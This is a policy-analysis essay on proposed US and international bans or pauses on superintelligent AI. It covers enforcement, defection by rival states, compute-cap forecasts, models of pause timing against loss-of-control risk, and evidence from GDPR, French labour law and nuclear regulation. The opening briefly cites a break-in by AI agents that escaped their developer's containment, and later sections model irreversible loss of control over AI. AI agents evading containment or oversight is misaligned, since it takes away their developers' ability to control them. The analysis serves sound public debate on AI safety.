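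The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this argument, because the agents were far from superintelligent and their developer was trying to contain them. That makes it hard to trust a developer's assurance that it will work out how to control more capable systems in time, though the break-in doesn't show that controlling them is impossible.

A ban would also free companies from a race that some of them dislike. Sanders's Senate office quotes earlier promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could not make their systems safe, and says neither has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. A statute would bind all companies, at least those within one country, so none of them would lose business to the others by stopping alone or risk an antitrust suit by agreeing with the others to stop.

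Some people inside the industry also endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said that "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path. Both spoke for themselves, and their endorsements don't show how common their views are at their companies. But they work close to the technology, and supporting the bill was hardly in their financial interest.

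Others support a prohibition that would end under certain conditions. A bill on data centres published by Sanders's Senate office quotes a call from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, for a prohibition lasting until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The Sanders and Casar ban is permanent, so proof that superintelligence could be safe would not lift it. Congress could repeal the law, but a minority of senators could block the repeal. The conditional version is easier to defend because it is based on the fact that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, and it could end if that changed.

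### Lost benefits

Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), called the bill "a profound mistake", because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families. Supporters of the ban reply that people would keep today's models and could still develop specialised systems, and Casar said he was excited about AI's potential in medicine. Their reply is stronger for the permanent ban than for the pause, which would stop work on general models well below superintelligence. Some of the benefits Castro describes might also need a system that reasons across many fields, which the ban would forbid.

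Rough figures show what the disagreement depends on. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safe superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a ban would delay it by ten years. The delay would cost 60 million lives. There are about 8.2 billion people, so the ban would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the probability of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points:

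60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7%

If the delay lasted 50 years, the ban would have to lower the probability by about 3.7 percentage points. Anyone who counts future generations would accept a far smaller reduction. But if researchers made no progress on safety during the delay, the ban would postpone the danger without reducing it, and most of what people gave up by waiting would bring nothing in return. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on what safety researchers could achieve without stronger models. Castro's supporters could argue that the most useful safety research needs those models, while MIRI's could answer that researchers don't yet understand the ones they have.

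Axios mentions a different criticism, that talk of an AI apocalypse is a form of hype and society should focus on how AI affects people now. If superintelligence is impossible, a law against it would have very few drawbacks. The pause would still have major drawbacks, because it would apply to models companies are already developing.

### Who would hold the power

A ban could leave the most powerful AI with the government. Officials would grant charters, inspect everybody's models and supervise the destruction of prohibited ones, so they would learn a good deal about how to build prohibited models. An agency could also use its power over charters to punish a company it disliked. Some critics thought the Commerce Department was punishing Anthropic in June. A ban would also protect companies that already had strong models from competitors trying to catch up.

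Supporters answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Whoever controlled such a system might not need workers, soldiers or voters, and Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders says the present path leaves the future to a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs". His argument is strong if the ban applies to everyone, including the armed forces. According to the sponsors' summary, no "person or entity" may develop superintelligence. But American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2019, so Congress would need to name military and intelligence agencies to be sure the ban covered them. MIRI's draft avoids this gap because governments themselves promise to stop.

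### Enforcement

Criminal penalties work best when people can tell beforehand what is illegal. A developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, so an engineer could break the law without intending to. The bill reduces this problem by requiring recklessness, which in American criminal law means knowing of a substantial risk and ignoring it. An engineer who didn't know of the risk would usually not be guilty. But an engineer can't judge the risk of creating a superintelligence without knowing what counts as one, and judges can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague. Sanders and Casar could answer that the new department's rules would fill in the details, and that the pause already has a fairly clear threshold of 10^25 operations.

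People might also break the law in secret. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in three days, and that many chips is about 1.5% of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. MIRI's best reply is that China had no reason to stop the smugglers. Under the agreement, both governments would be looking for hidden chips, and a data centre of that size uses roughly as much electricity as a small town. Inspectors would still have trouble finding clusters of a few hundred chips. Those clusters would also become more dangerous as methods improved, which is why the draft restricts research as well as hardware.

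A ban on research would be the hardest part of these proposals to enforce. Casar says his bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more advanced versions of itself without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. AI already does some of this work at the leading laboratories under human direction. A company could comply by having an employee approve each step, even if the employee understood little of it. An inspector would have to judge whether the employee was really in charge.

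### Defection by other states

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. American developers would quickly lose their lead if they stopped completely and Chinese developers continued. The bill directs the United States to seek agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop others, but the pause would begin even if nobody else agreed.

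Sanders and Casar can argue that the United States would negotiate more credibly if it had already paused. It has most of the world's AI computing power, and other governments have little reason to limit themselves while it continues development. But a country that has already paused has less to offer in exchange for the other side's restraint. A bill would keep that bargaining power if it delayed the American pause until China accepted the same limits, although each government might then wait for the other to act first.

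MIRI's draft deals with this problem better, because the two countries would stop together and could inspect each other, but it is much further from adoption. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A more limited deal has some support. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, but he did not endorse the Sanders and Casar ban and asked for "a more measured approach". An agreement on inspections would give both countries practice at checking each other's data centres, which they would need before either could rely on a ban, but it would not stop either from building superintelligence.

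## How much a limit on computing power would slow progress

The Sanders and Casar bill and MIRI's draft agreement both restrict what developers may build based on training compute, while export controls restrict the chips themselves. The delay from any of these limits depends on how much of AI's progress comes from extra computing power rather than better methods, and on whether researchers need more computing power to find those methods. Published estimates differ widely, partly because they concern different kinds of limit.

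### A model in which progress follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends between 2019 and 2025: the time horizon of AI agents doubled about every seven months, and the compute that developers used for research grew at a steady exponential rate. They then assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A, so doubling A would let a developer reach the same time horizon with half the compute.

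Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which also use chips. If E is the compute spent on experiments, the model assumes:

speed of improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, so each further 10% gain in efficiency takes more experiments than the last. When E grows steadily, these two effects settle into a balance, and A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. The time horizon then follows both:

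growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in C + growth in A)

The researchers estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute, with the same algorithms, would make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Because A depends on experiments, both terms in the brackets rise and fall with compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research computing, the result is a simple proportion:

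future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Halving the exponential growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute at fivefold a year, and half that exponential rate is about 2.2-fold a year. Developers would still use more compute every year, but less than they had planned.

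To test part of the model, Whitfill and his colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model family. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods but varied the compute, which isolates its effect. A single slope for compute explained 91% of the variation in time horizon, after allowing each family and benchmark its own starting level. The figure rose to 95% when the researchers adjusted for some models having been trained inefficiently for their size.

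The test shows that more training compute lengthens the time horizon when algorithms stay the same, but it doesn't show the other half of the argument, that algorithms would improve more slowly with fewer experiments. The gains from compute levelled off slightly among the largest models. When the researchers allowed for that, their estimate of how long a compute slowdown would delay AI that can do week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

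Their main forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

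### From 27 hours to a month of work

AI has since improved faster than either of those forecasts assumed. The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours, and it doubles about every 3.6 months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours:

log2(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings

At the current pace, 2.6 doublings take about 9.5 months, so AI would reach month-long tasks around September 2027. If compute growth halved and the proportional model held, each doubling would take 7.2 months and all 2.6 would take 19 months. The limit would therefore delay the milestone by about 9.5 months.

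Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which both human researchers and experiments contribute to better algorithms. If the number of researchers kept growing while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. The step to month-long tasks would then take about 17 months.

The starting point is less certain than these figures suggest. In January METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. It also acknowledged that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. Its November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful.

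The time horizon is much shorter for everyday research. OpenAI's agents complete slightly under half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, which suggests a horizon of roughly three hours. Reaching a month of work would take 5.8 more doublings. Even at 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 21 months, and halving the growth rate would add another 21. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon for real work at OpenAI is also growing much more slowly than forecasters projected from METR's chart, at least at 80% reliability. If so, month-long research tasks are further off, and a limit on compute would delay them longer.

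### Why progress has sped up without faster compute growth

The time horizon now doubles almost twice as fast as it did between 2019 and 2025. If compute alone explained this, training compute would have needed to grow about 23-fold a year instead of fivefold. It apparently did not grow that fast at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was sure that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

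That 80% is very uncertain. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Epoch AI dates an acceleration in several measures of capability to 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models. Those models rely on reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Developers could expand this training very quickly at first because it used little of their compute. They can't keep expanding it that quickly once it uses most of their compute, so some of the recent speed may be temporary.

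Either way, the simple proportion no longer describes the recent past. Whitfill and colleagues had warned that it would stop holding if AI could do so much research that labour replaced compute as the main source of better algorithms. They explicitly ruled out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself faster and faster without more chips.

Compute can hold research back even when AI does much of the work. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that making Anthropic's researchers 3.5 times as productive would only double the company's overall research speed, because research needs both labour and compute. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff, which suggests they saw these losses as about equally bad.

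These answers imply rough values for how much research speed depends on labour and compute, if speed is modelled as labour raised to one power times experimental compute raised to another, with the two powers adding up to one. The power on compute is about 0.45 based on METR's guess, 0.59 based on OpenAI's survey, and 0.33 based on the estimate that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI. Halving experimental compute while keeping the same labour would then slow algorithmic research by 20% to 34%.

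The calculation assumes that labour stays the same, but AI labour also needs chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000. A limit on the number of chips a company owns would make it divide them between experiments and agents, while a limit only on training runs would not restrict its use of agents.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives other reasons compute might still limit progress. Some better algorithms may only work with larger training runs. AI agents may also be good at raising benchmark scores but poor at making breakthroughs that let a model learn efficiently in a new setting. METR saw no major obstacle to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, in compute or anything else, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times.

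### What researchers could discover under a cap

Past research offers more direct evidence of how much compute new algorithms need. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each, he read the original paper, added up the operations its experiments used, and noted how powerful the hardware was.

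Some of the most important ideas took very little computing power to develop. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. DeepSeek later used about 80,000 times as many operations to train V3. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations. They were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. But some of these nine needed many chips at once. To test ZeRO, a method for spreading training across a large cluster, its inventors used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

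Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a legal cap on compute. About half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model (on the order of 10^21 operations), and about half with only eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. Chinese developers have produced many efficient methods, which is consistent with this.

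His method leaves out several costs, most of which make caps look weaker than they would be:

- Papers report the experiments that worked, and researchers may have spent far more compute on ideas that failed.
- A small experiment can suggest an idea, but a developer may need a much larger one before risking it on a frontier model.
- Each paper builds on earlier work, whose compute he does not count.
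- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep many of their methods secret, and those may need more compute.

The study also covers only pretraining, although reinforcement learning now matters a great deal. It counts every innovation equally, but a cap that blocked half of them could prevent much more or much less than half of the progress, depending on which ones it blocked.

The analysis makes the caps look stronger by leaving out how researchers would have adapted to them. They had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner. They might also have looked for methods that work on small computers, and those methods are the most likely to undermine the cap.

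The compute used to develop new ideas is also rising, by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation of this kind would take 10^24 operations, the most that MIRI's draft allows for a single training run. A cap that would have blocked few discoveries in 2020 could therefore block many in 2028.

### Two kinds of limit, two kinds of delay

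Barnett and Whitfill seem to disagree because they measure different effects. Barnett considers only better algorithms, while the Whitfill model also includes the direct benefit of training with more compute. A cap on training could remove that benefit even if it left researchers free to find new methods.

The formula for growth in the time horizon can combine the effects of compute and algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year, though their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Training compute grew fivefold a year, so by this estimate compute accounted for about 56% of the growth in capability and algorithms for 44%. If the recent acceleration came entirely from algorithms, their share has since risen to about 71%. The table shows how long the time horizon would take to grow from 27 to 167 hours under each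 split, compared with 9.5 months if nothing changes.

| Effect of the limit | Older split (44% algorithms) | Recent split (71% algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows half as fast | 13 months | 11 months |
| Training compute stops growing | 22 months | 13 months |
| Training compute stops growing and algorithms improve half as fast | 43 months | 27 months |

These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured the recent split. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations fits the right-hand column better. In that column, freezing the size of training runs delays month-long tasks by only about four months, and a limit causes a long delay only if it also slows research.

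The table also assumes a steady rate of progress after the limit takes effect. If a law fixed the total number of chips instead of slowing its growth, the equation for A implies that algorithms would keep improving, but each doubling in efficiency would take longer than the last. AI researchers could offset some of this slowdown by becoming more capable, which the equation leaves out. A cap set far below current use, such as the one in MIRI's draft, would stop developers from training another model at today's scale. The delay would last until better algorithms allowed them to train an equally capable model within the cap.

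### How a fixed threshold loses force

If researchers cut the compute needed for a given capability by the same factor every year, simple arithmetic gives the time until a developer needs only a tenth as much:

years = log(10) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly improvement that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. For a model that initially needs 10,000 chips to train, the last column of the table shows when 10 chips would be enough to train an equally capable one in the same time.

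| Yearly improvement | Tenfold fall in compute | Thousandfold fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 years |

Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would thus offset about two years of progress at the slowest of these rates and seven months at the fastest. A legislature that reviews its threshold every few years could easily fall behind. It would also have to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch a particular danger, such as the ability to design a weapon, has to fall as methods improve, but repeatedly lowering one meant to catch only the most advanced models would bring in more and more ordinary ones.

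Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters. Developers might spread one large training run over many small clusters, each of them legal. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or look for unusual traffic between them, but a skilled developer might hide the traffic. If a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible. He therefore argues that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He works at MIRI, which wants such limits, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on MIRI's position.

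The table may exaggerate how fast small clusters catch up. If some efficiency gains appear only in large training runs, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests they might, an improvement that saves a frontier developer 90% of its compute could save a small group much less. A strict cap might also lose its effect more slowly because it would make large experiments illegal.

Training thresholds do little once a dangerous model exists. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but somebody with a copy can run it on a few. If the model could do AI research, they could use it to look for better algorithms without another large training run.

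### When a pause lowers total risk

A pause is useful for safety only if something makes AI less dangerous by the time development resumes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models this for the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The model uses figures from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The group judges that, at full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers put the danger far lower, with medians of 5% to 10%.

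The model has two sources of danger. One comes from having a capable system in the world, and it adds up with every month that passes. The other comes from building a stronger system, and it depends on how far capability advances. Safety research reduces both:

danger per month = (danger of the current model + danger of each advance × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause stops the danger from new advances, but the current model remains dangerous throughout. If *m* is the rate at which research reduces later danger, *H* the total danger still ahead, and *w* the danger of standing still for a month, a short pause is worth:

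benefit per month = m × H − w

A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to *H* = 1.39. At the start of the period, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 from the total. The benefit shrinks as development continues, because the current model becomes more dangerous and less of the danger lies ahead. After about 16 of the 18 months, pausing does more harm than good.

Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual level, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The productivity of safety research was chosen to produce that drop. If the developer moved its research chips to safety work during the pause and then followed its original schedule a year late, the chance would fall to 15%.

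All of this depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it achieved nothing, slowing down would make catastrophe more likely in this model, because people would spend longer alongside dangerous systems. Gan tests a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of a developer's compute, down from 50%. If safety research achieved nothing, that rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

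The best date for a pause also depends on whether early lessons still apply to later models. If half of those lessons became obsolete over the period, and stronger models made safety research three times as productive, the best 12-month pause would begin after about nine months. If only one of these were true, it would begin at or near the start.

### Unused chips and rapid catch-up

Chip factories would keep making chips during a pause unless a law stopped them. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a developer that pauses for a year comes back with four times as much. Research speed in the scenario rises with the square root of compute, so the developer then works twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause. By his equations, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month period delays the end by only about 5 months, because the developer then makes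 18 months of progress in about 11. A 12-month pause that begins at month 12 delays the end by about 9 months.

In the model, this catch-up can lower the risk. A 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learned anything during it, because people would later spend less time alongside each dangerous system. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the total risk, because the extra danger of waiting would outweigh that gain.

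The result assumes, questionably, that an advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. Rodriguez points out that faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps to build the next. Gan acknowledges that if faster advances are more dangerous, catching up after a pause could raise the total risk.

Catch-up also depends on investors continuing to pay for chips that developers can't use for research. Investors might do so, since customers would still use existing models. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that even small obstacles to releasing models slow the growth of revenue and therefore of compute, so a long pause could leave developers with fewer new chips than Gan assumes. Governments could also limit chip production directly, but MIRI's draft would let manufacture continue and send new chips to monitored sites, so a large stock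 could still build up.

### Pauses when a rival is catching up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country to the model, starting six months behind the leader. After the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. The 81% figure comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's estimates, and nobody has measured it directly. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months.

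Growth in computing power gradually undermines a joint pause. Suppose both countries stop and the follower later resumes in secret. If it resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. After a year of pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips. Inspectors who need ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

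With Gan's example costs and benefits, the two countries have reason to keep such an agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement unworkable from the first day. He invented the values for national control and survival, so these figures show how much the cost of monitoring could matter and are not forecasts.

The benefit of a joint pause also depends on what happens after one country builds top-expert AI. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 24-month joint pause reduces it to 7% if the first country to finish can then remove the danger from both programmes, but only to 79% if the other country completes its own programme with its weaker safety research.

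## What regulation did to innovation in other industries

Most forecasts of how far a law would slow AI rest on numbers nobody has measured. For older industries, economists have counted what companies invented, launched or funded before and after a rule changed. Some of the best recent evidence comes from European privacy law and French labour law. Nuclear power is the best-known case of an industry that nearly stopped growing under heavy regulation, though people still argue about how much of the slowdown regulation caused.

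### App launches under Europe's data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts how companies use personal data and lets people demand that a company delete theirs. The law covers any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell by about a third during 2018, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. Of the 650 German developers they also surveyed, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

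The drop in launches probably harmed users more than the withdrawals did. Developers know how much an existing app earns, so they withdraw the ones that hardly anybody uses. They can't predict which new apps will succeed, so fewer launches also mean fewer hits. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total. Janßen and colleagues use a model of the market to estimate that the law will eventually reduce the value people get from apps by 32%, leaving aside any privacy benefits that users don't notice.

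The law applied to nearly every app, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google caused most of the withdrawals, because it had begun clearing outdated apps out of its store. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect, while the number in Apple's store stayed level that spring. This is a strong objection to the figure for withdrawals but a weaker one to the figure for launches, which also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up had no effect. A maturing market could have reduced launches in both stores, so the GDPR may not account for the whole fall.

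### Venture investment

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared the change in European venture deals after the GDPR took effect with the change in American deals over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. The American change is used to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law. By this measure, European technology start-ups closed 26.1% fewer deals a month. The number of deals fell by 22% for foreign investors and 12% for local ones.

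Anything else that helped American start-ups in 2018 would look like an effect of the GDPR. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) therefore also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't. A general European slump would have hurt both. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones still fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy European industries relative to the others. That figure covers only one kind of deal, so it doesn't replace the 26.1%, but it makes a real effect of the GDPR more likely.

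Both figures can exaggerate the worldwide loss. If an investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, Europe loses a deal and the United States gains one. The measured gap grows by two deals, but the world total stays the same.

### Fewer products that were new to the market

App and deal counts don't show what kind of innovation companies gave up. *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) used a German survey covering 2011 to 2020 to compare firms whose managers said data-protection rules affected their innovation with similar firms whose managers reported no effect. The table shows how the share of sales from new products changed, in percentage points.

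| Firms | Radical products (new to the market) | Incremental products (new only to the firm) |
|---|---|---|
| All affected firms | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Firms that the rules hindered | −1.2 | +1.6 |
| Firms that the rules helped | No significant change | +5.5 |

Total innovation did not change significantly. Blind and his colleagues think that compliance forced firms to review their software and data, which revealed ways to improve existing products but left fewer resources for inventing new ones. The shift toward improving existing products came mainly from small and young firms. The law may also have held back early uses of AI, which often needed personal data and accounted for almost a fifth of German sales of radical products in 2018.

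The study classified firms as affected based on their managers' own answers, and a manager whose project had failed might have blamed the law. It also covers only three years under the GDPR, one of which was the first year of the pandemic.

### French firms with just under 50 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. A company with 49 therefore has a reason not to grow. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, looked for the effect on patents among 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms with a patent rose steadily with size, then dipped just below the threshold.

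Firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, so the economists also looked at how firms responded to changes in foreign demand, which they didn't control. When a firm's export market grew by 10%, the firm usually patented about 1.1% more. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, apparently because they passed up chances to grow that would have taken them over the regulatory threshold.

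The economists then built a model of the whole economy, in which the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation by 5.7%. That would lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The dip below 50 employees was observed, but the 5.7% estimate depends on the model being right about firms far from the threshold.

The French rules reduced only incremental patents. A firm that is going to cross the employee threshold anyway wants an invention big enough to pay for the extra duties. The German result for the GDPR was the opposite, probably because the two laws impose costs in different ways. The French rules penalise growth, so small gains aren't worth having, while the GDPR took up time and money that firms might have spent on ambitious projects. Regulation therefore doesn't consistently favour either small or large inventions. The French rules also shifted patents towards labour-saving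 automation, presumably because machines don't count as employees.

### How much regulation raised the cost of nuclear power

American companies built most of the country's nuclear reactors from the 1960s through the 1980s. Between the 1990s and 2020 they started only two projects, and the owners of one abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Costs had risen so much that few utilities wanted a new plant.

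The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulators for much of the increase in reactor costs. Costs jumped twice, each time after an overhaul of the rules. The first jump came after a 1971 court decision that subjected reactor licensing to broad environmental review. Reactors finished under the new rules cost about 25% more and took over two years longer. The second came after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when regulators added hundreds of requirements, many of them for plants already under construction. The median cost of those plants was 2.8 times that of earlier ones. The institute accepts that inflation and a lack of standard designs also contributed.

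*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering services and site supervision, rather than to materials, equipment and construction labour. Regulation could still be responsible, because new safety rules create this kind of work. A government database from 1988 attributed the rise to new rules, constant redesign, rework and low morale, which reinforced one another.

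But some of the increase had little to do with safety. The cost of a reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and regulation explains only part of that. Workers at recent plants were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had expected. Regulation was probably a major cause of the industry's decline, but neither analysis reliably estimates how much of the decline it caused.

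Politics also affected nuclear power. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that construction slowed sharply after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, especially in democracies. In the United States, donations from fossil-fuel interests became strongly linked to votes against nuclear power. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) adds that the slowdown kept older, less safe plants running longer. A law that blocks only new AI models could likewise keep people on older ones with weaker safeguards, although an older model can usually do less damage.

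### How policy can redirect research

Companies choose research projects partly by expected profit. If a law makes one kind of invention less profitable, researchers may move to another kind instead of stopping work. Economists call this directed technical change. It gives governments a reason to intervene when an invention harms people who neither buy nor sell it, because its maker would otherwise ignore that harm.

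The car industry provides some of the best evidence. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, a 2016 study by Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, used car patents from 80 countries to compare companies whose main markets had different fuel prices, including tax. A company that faced prices 10% higher filed about 10% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. Companies also tended to keep working on the technology they already knew, so an early change of direction could last for decades.

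Fuel taxes worked partly because drivers could measure what they saved. A government that wanted to steer AI companies towards safer designs would have no equally simple quantity to tax. It could pay for safety research or make developers liable for harm, but somebody would still have to judge which designs were safer.

Early choices can also push an industry toward a less promising technology. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (2024), Bryan and Teodoridis describe how American researchers worked on dozens of reactor types in the 1950s. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules suited those designs. Light-water reactors came to dominate, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for safety or efficiency. The US Navy also contributed to their dominance, because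 it had already paid to develop them for submarines.

Bryan and Teodoridis see a similar danger in limiting the size of AI models, because larger models may turn out to be easier to understand and control. They also cite an argument by the economist Joshua Gans about two competing designs, one that has shown both benefits and harms and one that nobody has tested. Punishing work on the first may push companies to the second, which could be just as harmful and less useful.

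For these reasons they generally prefer liability after the event to bans beforehand, except where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable. Their advice suits mistakes that a company can pay for and correct, but it is much less convincing for a catastrophic loss of control over AI, because no developer could pay for the damage.

### The case for adopting a risky technology gradually

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have modelled how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster, with some of the damage irreversible. Nobody knows at first whether the technology is dangerous, but each year without a disaster makes that less likely. In their model, the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and speed up as confidence in its safety grows.

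A simple example shows how the learning works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause a visible disaster in any given year with a probability of 20%. After five quiet years, the chance that it is dangerous is:

(0.1 × 0.8^5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8^5 + 0.9) ≈ 3.5%

Waiting therefore has value even if nobody does any safety research in the meantime. Companies adopt AI too quickly because they earn the profits but don't bear all the damage. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this. If the government can't tailor a tax that finely, Bryan and Teodoridis explain, in the model it may be best to keep AI out of high-risk industries until its use in lower-risk ones has shown that harm is unlikely. A nuclear plant, for example, would wait until AI had proved controllable elsewhere.

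Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster, if the possible damage grows along with the benefits. Many people would expect the opposite, since faster improvement means that each year of delay gives up more benefits.

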